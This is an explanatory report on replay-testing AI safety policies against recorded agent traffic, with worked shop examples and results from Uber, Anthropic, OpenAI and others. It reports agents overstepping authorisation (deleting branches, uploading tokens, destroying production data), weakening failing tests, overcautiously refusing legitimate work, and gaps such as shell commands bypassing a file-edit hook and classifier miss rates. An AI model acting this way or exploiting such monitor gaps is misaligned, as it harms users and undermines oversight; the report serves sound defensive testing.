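# Replay testing of AI safety policies on recorded traffic: risky, fixable and benign test sets

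## What does it mean to replay a safety policy on past traffic?

A safety policy is the part of an AI system that decides what happens to an input, an output or a tool call (a request by the model to run other software, such as a database search or a payment). The policy can block the item, modify it and let it continue, or allow it unchanged. It can be a list of written rules, a trained classifier or a prompt for a second language model. Replay testing means running a policy on inputs that the system has already recorded. Testers usually run a proposed version alongside the current one and look at where their decisions differ. The proposed version's decisions are saved to a file but not applied, so customers don't notice the test.

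Companies need replay testing because they edit their safety policies all the time, and any edit can break something that used to work. They may add a rule after an incident or loosen one after complaints. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the prompts, tools and capabilities of Uber's agents change often, so the policy has to change with them.

### Where a policy sits

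OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents, describes three places for an automatic check. An input guardrail runs before the main model and can stop a request before the expensive or dangerous part begins. An output guardrail checks or redacts the final answer before it leaves the system. A tool guardrail checks the arguments going into a single tool or the results coming out.

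A policy's position determines what it can check. Uber's system has the first two checks but not the third, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that it does not inspect the agent's intermediate actions. If an agent did something harmful partway through a conversation, the policy could catch it only if the final message revealed it. OpenAI's guide describes a related gap. When several agents hand work to each other, input guardrails run only for the first agent, so OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

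Even a check on the tool can miss things. Anthropic documents "hooks", functions that a developer registers to run at fixed moments in an agent's work. Its first example stops the agent's two file-editing tools from writing to a file named .env, where programmers often keep passwords. If the agent writes to the same file with a shell command, the hook never runs. A replay of that policy over recorded file edits could show no errors even though this gap remains.

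### Block, modify, allow

A safety policy can modify traffic as well as block or allow it, but products offer this option unevenly. A hook like Anthropic's can return changed arguments for a tool call. One example adds "/sandbox" to the front of a file path, so that the agent still writes its file, but in a place where it can do no damage. In AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the equivalent is masking, which replaces a name or an email address with a tag such as {NAME}. Only the filters for sensitive information can mask, while the product's other filters either block what they find or only report it.

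Many systems also have a fourth path, which is to ask a person. OpenAI's toolkit pauses the run until somebody approves or rejects the call. This mostly postpones the choice between blocking and allowing. But Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software vendor Coralogix, said in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that requiring approval for every production-related action stops agents from doing basic investigation. Replay tools count these pauses differently. ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run*, the manual of a small open-source tool, puts "deny" and "require approval" into one list of blocked calls. Anyone comparing block rates from two tools should first check how each one counts pauses.

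### Four recorded calls

Suppose a shop runs a customer-support agent with tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send email. The shop's log contains four calls.

- The agent looks up an order for the customer who is asking about it. This is a benign case, and the policy should allow it unchanged.
- The agent emails that customer to confirm a refund and includes the full card number. This is a fixable case: the email has a legitimate purpose and a fault that the policy can remove, by cutting the number to its last four digits before the email goes out.
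- The agent emails a list of 2,400 customers to an unknown address outside the company. This is a risky case, and the policy should block it.
- The agent issues a refund of $1,840, when most of the shop's refunds are under $100.

People will disagree about the last one. The customer may be owed exactly that refund because an expensive sofa arrived broken. Perhaps no agent should move that much money without a person checking, even if the refund is owed. The amount could also be an error. *Chronicle* (2026), which turns six recorded agent incidents into reusable tests, includes one in which the agent set the refund amount to the order's identification number. A reviewer who sees only the tool's name, the order number and the amount may be unable to tell these cases apart. The price of the order would help, and it probably appears earlier in the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool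 calls, tool results and policy decisions in one session.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a method for building policy benchmarks, accepts a test case only if it has a definite right answer and a human has reviewed it. The refund would fail the first requirement until the shop decided how to handle large refunds. That seems right, because a case without an agreed answer can show that two policies differ but not which one is correct.

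The shop's current policy allows lookups and refunds, masks card numbers in outgoing email, and otherwise lets email through. After someone discovers the leaked customer list, the team proposes adding a rule that blocks every email to an address outside the company.

| Recorded call | Right decision | Current policy | Proposed policy | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Allow | Allow | Allow | None |
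| Email with card number | Modify | Modify | Block | Broken |
| Customer list to outside address | Block | Allow | Block | Repaired |
| Refund of $1,840 | Disputed | Allow | Allow | None |

The new rule stops the leak, but it also stops the refund confirmation, because customers have outside addresses too. The masking rule is still in place but no longer has any effect, since systems of this kind usually apply the strictest decision. In Anthropic's hooks, a single "deny" overrides any number of approvals, and AWS's *Policy Overview* describes the same principle for the rules that govern an agent's tools on its platform. A narrower rule that blocked only emails containing more than one customer's records would fix the third call and leave the second unchanged, at least in this log.

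A team that tests the new rule only against the leak will see it work and release it, then get complaints from customers who never got their confirmation. Running the proposed policy over the log first would have revealed the problem while it was still easy to fix.

### Naming the mistakes

The email with the card number is a regression, a case that the current policy handles correctly and the proposed policy handles wrongly. It is also a changed decision, which is any case the two policies decide differently, whichever is right. The customer list is a changed decision too, but it is a repair, because the proposed policy corrects the current policy's mistake. Replay by itself finds only changed decisions, and someone has to supply the right answer for each to sort them into regressions and repairs. If the shop also adopted a refund limit like the one in AWS's example, where an agent may process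 a refund only below $500, the refund of $1,840 would become a changed decision. Nobody could sort it until someone decided whether the agent should process that refund.

Two further terms describe the errors of a single policy. A false allow is a risky case that the policy lets through, as the current policy does with the customer list. A false block is a benign case that the policy blocks, as the proposed policy would do with any ordinary delivery notice. (The email with the card number is neither, since it was never fit to go out unchanged.) Each error has its own rate with its own denominator:

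- false allow rate = risky cases let through ÷ all risky cases
- false block rate = benign cases blocked ÷ all benign cases

Much of the literature writes "false negative" and "false positive" for these, with blocking as the positive result.

The separate denominators matter because a single accuracy figure can hide a sharp rise in one kind of error. Pal and colleagues tested several versions of Uber's policy on their own benchmark of 2,180 labelled messages, most of them synthetic. The results are a company's figures for its own product. Their best version gave the classifier a list of permitted kinds of request. When they added a list of forbidden kinds, overall accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 94.9%, but the false block rate, the share of legitimate requests wrongly refused, more than doubled from 3.6% to 8.2%.

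Tightening a policy doesn't always add many approval requests. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a paper on how far agents' actions can be reversed, replayed several policies over 1,209 recorded benign runs and a small set of attacks. A simple rule based on reading and writing covered 18 of 29 attack actions and would have asked for approval at 1,895 points in the benign runs. A stricter guard covered all 29 and would have asked at 1,904 points. All eleven extra catches depend on how the paper models exposure to web content. Still, the result suggests that the number of requests a stricter rule adds depends on the traffic and is hard to predict from reading the rule.

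A policy ought to do well on the messages that were used to adjust it, but that doesn't show how well it will do on others. Uber's team read the mistakes its policy had made and reworded the list of permitted requests to match, which cut the rate at which the policy wrongly approved messages from 9.9% to 4.7%. To check whether such a gain extends to other messages, a team needs held-out cases, which are test cases that nobody used to write or adjust the policy. Pal and colleagues report a held-out check of their gain in an appendix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about scheduling coding agents' work rather than safety, recommends holding out a later stretch of time, so that the test also shows whether a result survives a shift in the workload. The shop could write its email rule from September's log and test it on October's.

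The live counterpart of replay is shadow mode, in which a proposed policy runs on current traffic and the system records its decisions without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a version of this for agents, with a running count of the requests whose outcome the proposed policy would have changed. Shadow mode has to wait days or weeks for traffic to arrive, whereas a replay can cover weeks of old traffic as fast as the policy will run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends doing both, starting with replay.

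### Origins in access control and fraud prevention

Administrators of large computer systems face the shop's problem whenever they change who has access to what. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* retrieves the access attempts of the last 90 days, replays them under the current permissions and then under the proposed ones, and lists the attempts whose result differs. Replaying them under the current permissions separates the effect of the proposed change from that of other changes made during those 90 days. The results include access revoked, access gained, and "unknown" for attempts that the simulator lacked the information to judge, a category that any replay probably needs. A simulation fails if the log holds more than 5,000 entries for the period.

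Replay testing borrows from fraud prevention the habit of checking a rule against outcomes. Stripe, the payments company, launched its fraud tool Radar in 2016 and calls testing a rule on past data "backtesting". When a merchant proposes a rule, Stripe finds the merchant's past payments that match it and sorts them into disputed, refunded, blocked or failed, and succeeded. A block rule is promising if it matches mostly disputed payments, but it will turn away good customers if it matches mostly successful ones. Stripe tells merchants that perfect rules are uncommon and that choosing a rule involves a trade-off. It also acknowledges that rules which allow more payments are harder to judge, because nobody can know which of the previously blocked payments would have been fraud. The shop would have the same problem if it had been blocking large refunds for a year, because its log would contain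 many refused requests but no record of what would have happened if the agent had paid them.

Small open-source tools now apply the method to AI agents. Aegis replays recorded actions against a current and a proposed policy and lists the actions that would get a different decision. ai-tool-guard runs recorded tool calls through a policy without executing any tool, and its manual suggests comparing two versions by subtracting one version's count of denials from the other's. This can mislead, because the difference would be zero if a revised rule released one wrongly blocked delivery notice and newly blocked another. The tool also returns every decision in the original order, so a team can compare the two versions call by call.

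## How does a replay run, and what must be recorded?

The simplest replay reruns only the policy and takes everything else from the log. A partial replay also reruns chosen parts of the agent, such as a refund tool with a new limit, while the other parts return what they returned in the original run. A full replay restores the whole system to a saved moment and lets it continue from there. Partial and full replays can be used to answer questions that the simplest kind can't, but they take more resources and need a fuller record.

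### Rerunning only the policy

Policy-only replay goes like this:

1. Load the trace and pick out every item on which the policy made a decision.
2. For each item, rebuild the input that the policy had at that moment: the tool's name and arguments, plus anything else the policy reads, such as the user's role or earlier messages.
3. Run the current policy on that input and compare its decision with the recorded one. If they differ, mark the item "unknown" and find out why before using it.
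4. Run the proposed policy on the same input and save its decision.
5. If the two policies disagree, add the item to the list of changed decisions, with both decisions and the rule behind each.

Step 3 checks the log. It is tempting to skip because it doesn't test the new policy. A mismatch can mean that someone has edited the policy since the log was recorded, that the log lacks part of the input, or that the policy is a language model and doesn't always give the same answer.

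Suppose the shop drops its plan to block all outside email. It now proposes two narrower rules: block any email that contains more than one customer's records, and block any refund of $500 or more.

| Recorded call | Recorded decision | Current policy, rerun | Proposed policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Allow | Allow | Allow | Unchanged |
| Email with card number | Modify | Allow | Allow | Unknown |
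| Customer list to outside address | Allow | Allow | Block | Changed |
| Refund of $1,840 | Allow | Allow | Block | Changed |

The email counts as unknown because the log holds the sent version, in which the card number was already cut to four digits. The current policy has nothing left to mask and allows the email. Without step 3, the replay would report the email as unchanged even if the proposed policy had lost its masking rule. The shop needs to log the email as it was before the policy modified it.

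A replay runs each policy once per recorded item. Written rules need negligible compute, but a policy that consists of a prompt needs two model calls per item.

The sample report in Aegis' *Policy as Code for AI Agents* first lists the rules that the edit added, removed or modified. A table then gives the old and new decision for each recorded action, with the label "BREAKING" if the new policy would block it and "STRICTER" if it would now require approval. The report ends with totals for the example's 247 actions, of which 12 are newly blocked, 8 now need approval and 227 are unchanged. Aegis can also stop a release automatically, but only if the proposed policy would newly block something. It would therefore stop the shop's new email rule, which prevents a leak, and allow a later edit that permitted the leak again.

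A missing input can be hard to spot in such a report. The ai-tool-guard manual page *Simulation & Testing* replays five recorded calls against a policy that lets users add items to a cart only if they have a role, such as "customer". The recorded cart call has no role, and the printed totals omit it, covering only the other four calls. A report's totals should add up to the number of calls loaded.

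### Rerunning part of the agent

Policy-only replay can show that a new limit would block the $1,840 refund, but testing whether the refund tool handles the refusal properly requires running the tool's code.

*Chronicle*, which two Microsoft researchers published in September 2026 with an open-source tool of the same name, describes how to record and replay an agent's run. Developers mark the agent's boundaries, the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Each time the agent crosses a boundary, the tool saves the input and output, along with settings such as the model version. For a replay, developers pick which crossings run live, and the others return their saved output.

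In the refund incident, the agent entered the order number as the refund amount. The test reuses the model's recorded first response, which contains the oversized refund request. It then runs the refund tool live with its new cap, followed by the final model call. The test passes if the cap stopped the refund.

The tool matches crossings by name and count. The third time the new code calls the order lookup, it receives the third saved lookup. If the record holds three lookups and the code makes only two, or makes a fourth, the replay stops with an error. This seems right, since the alternative is to guess an answer. When the team sees the error, it knows to record the case again.

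The paper acknowledges two gaps. First, counting calls doesn't catch a change in their order. If the new code sends the confirmation email before the refund instead of after it, and both responses come from the record, each count is still one and the replay raises no error. According to the paper, a check on call order would close this gap with little overhead, but the tested release doesn't have one. Second, if the agent draws a random number outside a marked boundary, that call runs live and can give a different answer on every replay.

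The test of the method used six small agents, each of which reproduces one incident in three steps: a model call, a tool call and another model call. In one incident, the agent is asked to sell about $1,000 of stock but sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Each incident has three versions: an unguarded tool, a tool with a guard, and a harmless edit that a good test should accept. Partial replay gave the right verdict on all three versions in all six incidents. A baseline that takes every output from the record failed every version, because it never ran the tool and so returned the recorded bad result whether or not a guard existed.

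They also made 192 small changes to the code of the guarded tools, such as replacing ">" with "≥", to see which ones the tests would detect. Partial replay detected 51 and the baseline detected none. Of the 141 changes partial replay missed, 31 affected only details that the test ignores on purpose, such as a status label. The other 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. For example, a recording of a $1,840 refund can't show whether a $500 limit also applies to a refund of exactly $500, so a team that wants to test that case has to write it by hand.

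The results show that the mechanism works on cases made for it. The same researchers wrote the incidents, guards and checks together and replaced the models with fixed simulations, so the six out of six result is not a detection rate for production agents. The test ran quickly. Recording added 23 microseconds per crossing, and one pass over all six incidents took 3.6 milliseconds. With real models running live, their calls would take up nearly all of the running time.

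What the team has changed determines which parts should run live. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a replay that reuses the recorded tool results but redoes the reasoning with a new model or prompt. It proposes replaying batches of past investigations (50 in its example) and comparing the new conclusions with the old ones.

### Keeping a replay from repeating real actions

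If a replay runs the refund tool live, it may send the customer another $1,840. *DNative-Twin* (2026), a framework for reconstructing agents' decisions, lists three substitutes for a real tool: its recorded response, a read-only copy of the system, or a stub that imitates the expected result or failure.

A replay is safe only if every tool has such a substitute. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) tested his own open-source recorder on ten recorded runs of an agent that decides whether software is ready for release. The recorder replaced the model's responses with recorded ones but left the agent's tools live. None of the ten replays made a live model call, but in eight of them the tools tried to reach real servers, and those replays did not finish within five minutes. The replay report still counted the tool calls as served from the record, so a team relying on it would have believed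 that its replay was cut off from the live system. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has since corrected the count.

*NovaFabric* (2026), an October technical report also by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, describes a later release that can return recorded tool results too, although he hasn't repeated the test on it. When a call has no recorded result, the release handles it according to the call's possible effects.

| Class of tool call | Example in the shop | May it run live? |
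|---|---|---|
| No effect | Adding up the prices in an order | Always |
| Read-only | Looking up an order | With permission for reads |
| Write that is harmless to repeat | Setting an order's status to "refunded" | With permission for writes |
| Write that is not harmless to repeat | Adding $20 of store credit | With permission for writes |
| Effect outside the system | Emailing a customer | With permission for outside effects |
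| Unknown | A tool that nobody has classified | With permission for unknown effects |

By default, a call with neither a recorded result nor permission ends the replay with an error. Calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, always count as unknown. For other tools, the protection depends on the developer's label. If a developer labels the refund tool as read-only, a replay with permission for reads could issue a real refund. The release reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so a careful team would run its replays without network access or real credentials.

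### Continuing from a saved state

Recorded responses cover only the calls the agent made in the original run. If the policy refuses the refund and the agent then looks up a different order, the log may have no response for that lookup. A replay from a saved state restores a working copy of the tools and their data, so it can show what the agent would do next under the new policy.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) shows how to set up a fair comparison. It studies agents that write a summary of their work for a successor. The researchers restored the environment to the moment of the handoff and ran the successor four times with the original summary and four times with an edited one, using the same random seeds for both. They also ran it with an unrelated sentence edited, to see how much any edit would change the outcome. The shop could use the same design to compare its current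 and proposed policies.

A saved state has to include both the files and the memory of the running programs. If only the files are restored, the programs' memory may still hold file contents that no longer exist. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured how long it takes to restore both for coding agents. Copying the files, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds, and only 4% of that was copying. Two existing sandboxes that also save memory took 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. The paper's own system, which saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint, took about 2 milliseconds. Half a second would be fast enough for most policy tests, and the model calls in each continuation probably take longer than the restore. The shop would still need stubs for the customer's bank and other people's mail servers, since it can't save their state.

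A restored state can also differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They counted a run as reproduced if the printed output, the database changes and the test verdict all matched. They reproduced 42 runs with the declared settings, and 68 when they reset the random number generator before every step. Of the 29 runs that did not match at first, 25 stopped at a difference in text about when a login token expires, and four had matching text but different database contents. The difference in text could still matter with a live agent, which can react to anything it reads.

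Even the runs that matched weren't always in the same state. In one case, Liu and Lu made the same password-reset request in two reruns that had passed all their checks. The responses were identical, but the two databases stored different reset codes because the random number generators had reached different positions.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) traced a similar problem to their snapshots. Their test environment makes tools fail at random, and the snapshots didn't include the current position in the stream of random numbers. Replay became exact once they saved that position. A seed is enough to repeat a run from the beginning, but a replay that starts midway also needs the position.

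### What to record

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every input that the policy read, before any modification | Running another policy on the same item |
| Policy name and version, decision, and rule applied | Checking that a rerun matches the original |
| Every tool result | Standing in for tools that must not run again |
| Settings, such as model version and sampling parameters | Telling a policy change from a change in the model |
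| Random seed, and the position in the random stream at each saved state | Repeating random events |

*Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, gives a test for the first two rows. A decision record is complete only if someone can use it to evaluate the decision again and get the same result from the same inputs. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise includes the policy's version in its minimal record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that if a record omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can work out afterwards whether the agent complied.

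Some inputs never appear in the conversation. For example, a rule that allows large refunds only for people who have been customers for more than a year needs the sign-up date, which the shop may keep in another database. If the current policy doesn't use that date, the log probably omits it too, and the shop can't replay the new rule until it adds the date. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) calls for saving only the state that the decision depended on. It also calls for recording refused attempts, which a log of completed actions would leave out. The shop needs those whenever it wants to loosen a rule, because a looser rule will differ mainly on calls that the current policy refused.

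A log that satisfies an auditor may be useless for replay. *Brain API* (2026) compares its own decision records with an ordinary log of approvals and refusals. The decision records were enough to answer all six of the paper's audit questions, while the ordinary log was enough to answer two. An auditor can check these decisions without seeing the original inputs, but a new policy needs those inputs to decide anything.

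Teams should also test the recorder. An earlier build of NovaFabric saved no network, file or approval events in any real run and gave no error. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the fault by comparing each log with a list of what it should have contained.

### What redaction can destroy

A log complete enough for replay will also contain card numbers and home addresses, so teams have good reason to redact it. Some keep no content. For example, *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy filter for assistants that watch a user's screen, logs its decisions but none of the text. Teams can use such a log to count how often the policy acted, but they can't run a new policy on it.

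Hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, have the same drawback. According to *Replayability*, the manual for another policy tool called CapFence, the software can re-evaluate any past decision. But its log keeps a hash of each request, and storing the full text is optional. A hash can confirm that a refund request hasn't changed since the shop logged it, but a new rule can't read the refund amount from the hash.

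Redaction can also remove the evidence of a fault. In the refund incident from *Chronicle*, replacing both the amount and the order number with "[NUMBER]" in the log would have hidden that they were equal.

To measure how often his redaction rules made mistakes, Seyedkazemi Ardebili planted 14 kinds of credential and 9 harmless identifiers in each of ten synthetic logs. The rules removed every credential, but in every log they also removed three of the harmless identifiers, including one shaped like a run's identification number, because these had the same length and characters as a key. His revised rules keep all nine harmless identifiers but miss an old type of key from one vendor, which looks exactly like a run number, so no pattern could separate the two.

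The shop could instead replace each sensitive value with a fake one in the same format, and use the same fake wherever that value appears. A made-up card number still triggers the masking rule, and a made-up customer number still connects the lookup to the refund. The refund amount should stay as it is, because the limit applies to it.

If the shop can't keep even a fake value, it can record a label instead. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can show whether protected data left a company only if the log labels the kind of data and the kind of channel. But labels preserve only the distinctions someone thought of at the time. If the shop records every address only as "personal data" and later wants a rule about addresses in one country, it can't test that rule on its old log.

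## How do you build the set of risky cases that must be blocked?

Suppose the shop's September log holds 50,000 tool calls, and one of them leaked the customer list. If the shop tests its new policy on 500 calls picked at random, there is a 99% chance that the leak isn't among them. The policy could then handle all 500 calls correctly without being tested on a leak.

Risky sessions are rare at large companies too. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, and many of those came from deliberate internal testing, according to IT Brief UK's report on the company's March 2026 disclosure. That is at most one session in 10,000, so a team sampling at random would have to read at least half a million sessions to find 50 such cases. The true share may be higher, because the count includes only sessions the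 monitor flagged.

Teams therefore have to collect risky cases on purpose. The mix of cases then no longer matches the traffic, and the false allow rate depends heavily on what the team chose to include.

### Incidents and provoked failures

Past incidents are the obvious place to start. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its coding agent's misbehaviour, and its March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some examples. The agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database.

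The post describes auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. To test the classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set is small because each example requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it.

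Incident logs miss problems that nobody noticed. According to OpenAI, its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, plus others they hadn't. In the shop, customers will complain if a refund never arrives but may keep quiet if they get $1,840 instead of $184.

A team with few recorded incidents can base cases on public incident records. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026), a paper on testing the software around agents, cites an AI Incident Database entry about an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent reportedly ran destructive commands during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and production data was lost. The shop could write a similar case for its own agent, but it would probably have to invent the commands and the conversation leading to them.

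Researchers can also provoke failures. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) used 642 recorded failures of coding agents from an earlier project. In that project, researchers took ordinary programming tasks and added one troublesome step to each, such as an unsafe request, a reference to a missing file or an instruction too vague to follow safely. Each record holds the instruction, the agent's actions, the tool outputs and the effects on the code, which is most of what a replay needs. The agents' actions were real, but researchers set up the situations, so the records can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

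### Red-team findings

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before they cause an incident. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week red-team project in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

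The new version caught about half of the attacks that the classifier had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both shared and unseen attacks, the false allow rate fell from 12% to 7%. That overall figure doesn't show the regressions, so it helps for the test set to include attacks that a policy already blocks as well as those that got through.

Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to live traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. A set built only from red-team findings will therefore contain too little of the well-meant overreach that fills Anthropic's incident log.

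Language models can write some of the attacks. Pal and colleagues had several models attack Uber's policy and gave them different amounts of inside information. Seeing the exact list of permitted requests helped the models most, although the policy still blocked more than 85% of the strongest model's attacks. However, the models often refused to take part, with refusal rates between 17% and 71% on the first message. The test therefore leaves out the attacks that models refuse to write, which may well be the worst ones.

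### Published benchmarks

Public collections of attacks are free and large, but pooling them can give misleading results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. It merges two closely related datasets, and of the resulting 17, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones.

A classifier trained on such a pool can score well by learning to recognise the datasets. If most of the attacks come from a password-guessing game and most of the benign prompts come from customer service, it only has to tell games from customer service. The paper therefore also tests classifiers on a whole dataset left out of training. A team that only wants to test a policy can take the simpler precaution of looking at the results for each dataset separately.

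Public benchmarks also don't account for each agent's purpose. A request to book a table for two is normal for a travel agent but out of place for a banking agent, so no single label in a general benchmark would be right for both. Uber's team built its own benchmark for this reason.

### Writing cases: Uber's PAGE

The benchmark, PAGE, covers four imagined agents, which handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Pal and colleagues started with 234 messages taken or adapted from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark with human-written tasks. They used AgentDojo's ordinary tasks as benign cases and its attackers' goals as risky ones. They then used Claude Opus 4.8 to write another 972 messages, most of them benign. They chose a model from a different family than the classifier under test so that the classifier would never classify its own output.

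Claude refused to write attacks, so the team generated 582 messages from templates. Each template is a sentence with blanks that are filled from short lists, which include nine outside addresses for stolen data, eight people whose data the attacker might want and seven authority figures to impersonate. The attacks fall into six families, from bulk export of data to changing an account's password. Templates make the set exactly reproducible and let the team control which kinds of attack it covers, but the messages resemble each other, and most are short and blunt.

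The team created another 288 messages by sending benign requests to the wrong agent and labelling them as ones to block. For example, a valid request to the travel agent is out of scope for the banking agent. These cases are harder than random off-topic text because they are fluent and sound like real tasks. The team also adapted 104 requests from AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful requests, bringing the total to 2,180.

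The table gives the share of risky messages that each version of the policy blocked. It leaves out 180 messages that mix a legitimate request with a forbidden one.

| What the classifier received | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% |
| A list of permitted requests | 96.8% | 83.3% |
| The same list, reworded after reading its errors | 97.0% | 93.5% |
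| A list of forbidden requests (blocklist) | 87.2% | 14.5% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% |

The blocklist caught attacks fairly well but did very badly on out-of-scope requests. Pal and colleagues explain that a blocklist lists attacks and doesn't describe the agent's job. The banking agent's policy lets through a polite request for a flight to Lisbon because the request resembles nothing on the list.

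The blocklist's false allow rate depends on which risky cases are in the set. It is about 13% on attacks alone and 49% on all the risky messages in the table, about half of which are out of scope. If one risky message in ten were out of scope, it would be about 20%. An overall false allow rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for each type of case.

The company decides whether out-of-scope requests belong in the risky set. Uber lets the owner of each agent choose whether the policy should reject them. A shop, for example, may not mind if its agent answers a question about the weather.

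### Keeping related cases together

Templates and incidents both produce near copies. If the shop's agent tried four times to send the customer list, the log holds four almost identical calls. If the shop writes its email rule after reading two of them and tests it on the other two, the rule will pass, but the shop will learn almost nothing about whether the rule blocks other leaks.

The remedy is to group related cases and assign each whole group either to writing the policy or to testing it. The right grouping depends on how the cases arose. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares classifiers that judge whether a model's answer is harmful, using answers from 16 models to the same questions. It keeps every answer to one question on the same side of the split, because otherwise a classifier could memorize the question instead of judging the answer. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*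 (2026), a test of AI tutors, groups variants of one trick question into a family and splits by family. Uber keeps variants from the same attack campaign together.

Software can find some related cases by their wording. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product, cuts each prompt into overlapping pieces of five characters and compares the sets of pieces:

similarity = pieces found in both prompts ÷ pieces found in either prompt

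The paper puts two prompts in the same group if their similarity score is about 0.8 or more. This method catches small edits but misses attacks rewritten in different words. A team that knows which incident or template a case came from should use that information first.

Dai and Wang split their 642 failures by task before writing any rules. They used 461 failures from 282 tasks to write 15 rules for a coding agent, such as not weakening a failing test to make it pass. They then gave the agent the other 100 tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%.

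No task was used both to write the rules and to test them, so the agent can't have benefited from rules written for the test tasks. But all the test runs used a copy of one codebase, so it's less clear how well the rules would work elsewhere. The rules also only instruct the agent and don't block anything. With the rules, the agent unnecessarily refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, compared with none without them. A test set containing only risky steps would not have revealed this.

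The held-out results for Uber's reworded list call for similar caution. Pal and colleagues split PAGE in half and tested each version of the list on messages not used to develop it. Accuracy rose from 92.4% with the first version to 96.0% with the second. However, PAGE contains template variants and repeats (only 1,725 of the 2,076 messages written for the four agents are unique). If copies or variants of the same message ended up in both halves, the second version's test was easier than a true held-out test.

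### Two tests of the same classifier

Claude Code's auto mode shows how much results can differ between two reasonable sets of risky cases. In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets: 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, the 52 overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside. Auto mode's classifier first runs a quick filter that flags anything suspicious, then a slower check with written reasoning that decides whether to block it.

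| Anthropic's test set | Error measured | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False allow rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | False allow rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but releases some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. The real overeager actions were also missed three times as often as the synthetic attempts. The two sets involve different kinds of harm, so this doesn't prove that synthetic cases are easier. But if Anthropic had only had the synthetic set, it would have measured a false allow rate of 5.7% and might have overlooked the classifier's main weakness. (Each of the 52 cases is worth about two percentage points, so the 17% is itself a rough figure.)

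A month later, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher false allow rate, 81.0%, from an independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts in which a user asks the agent to do routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs, deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. The user's aim is clear, but the prompt often leaves unclear exactly what the agent should act on. For example, the user may say only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", when jobs with similar names belong to other people or other tickets.

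The researchers separately varied how explicit the request was, how many targets it covered and how much was at stake. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unsafe because they touched a target outside the user's request. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones.

Most of the gap between 17% and 81% probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions are ones somebody happened to notice in real work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They say their rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's and doesn't show a flaw in the company's measurement.

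Both tests suggest that the classifier is weak at judging what the user has consented to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to overwriting the code's history. In almost all of AmPermBench's cases, the policy has to work out what the user's consent covers. The classifier is poorly equipped for this because it can't see tool results, which often show who owns a target. Anthropic hides them to protect the classifier from malicious instructions.

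A smaller part of the gap depends on which actions are counted. Auto mode allows some kinds of action as routine, without running the classifier on them, so Ji and colleagues give two sets of figures.

| Actions counted | Unsafe actions allowed | False allow rate | Safe actions blocked | False block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
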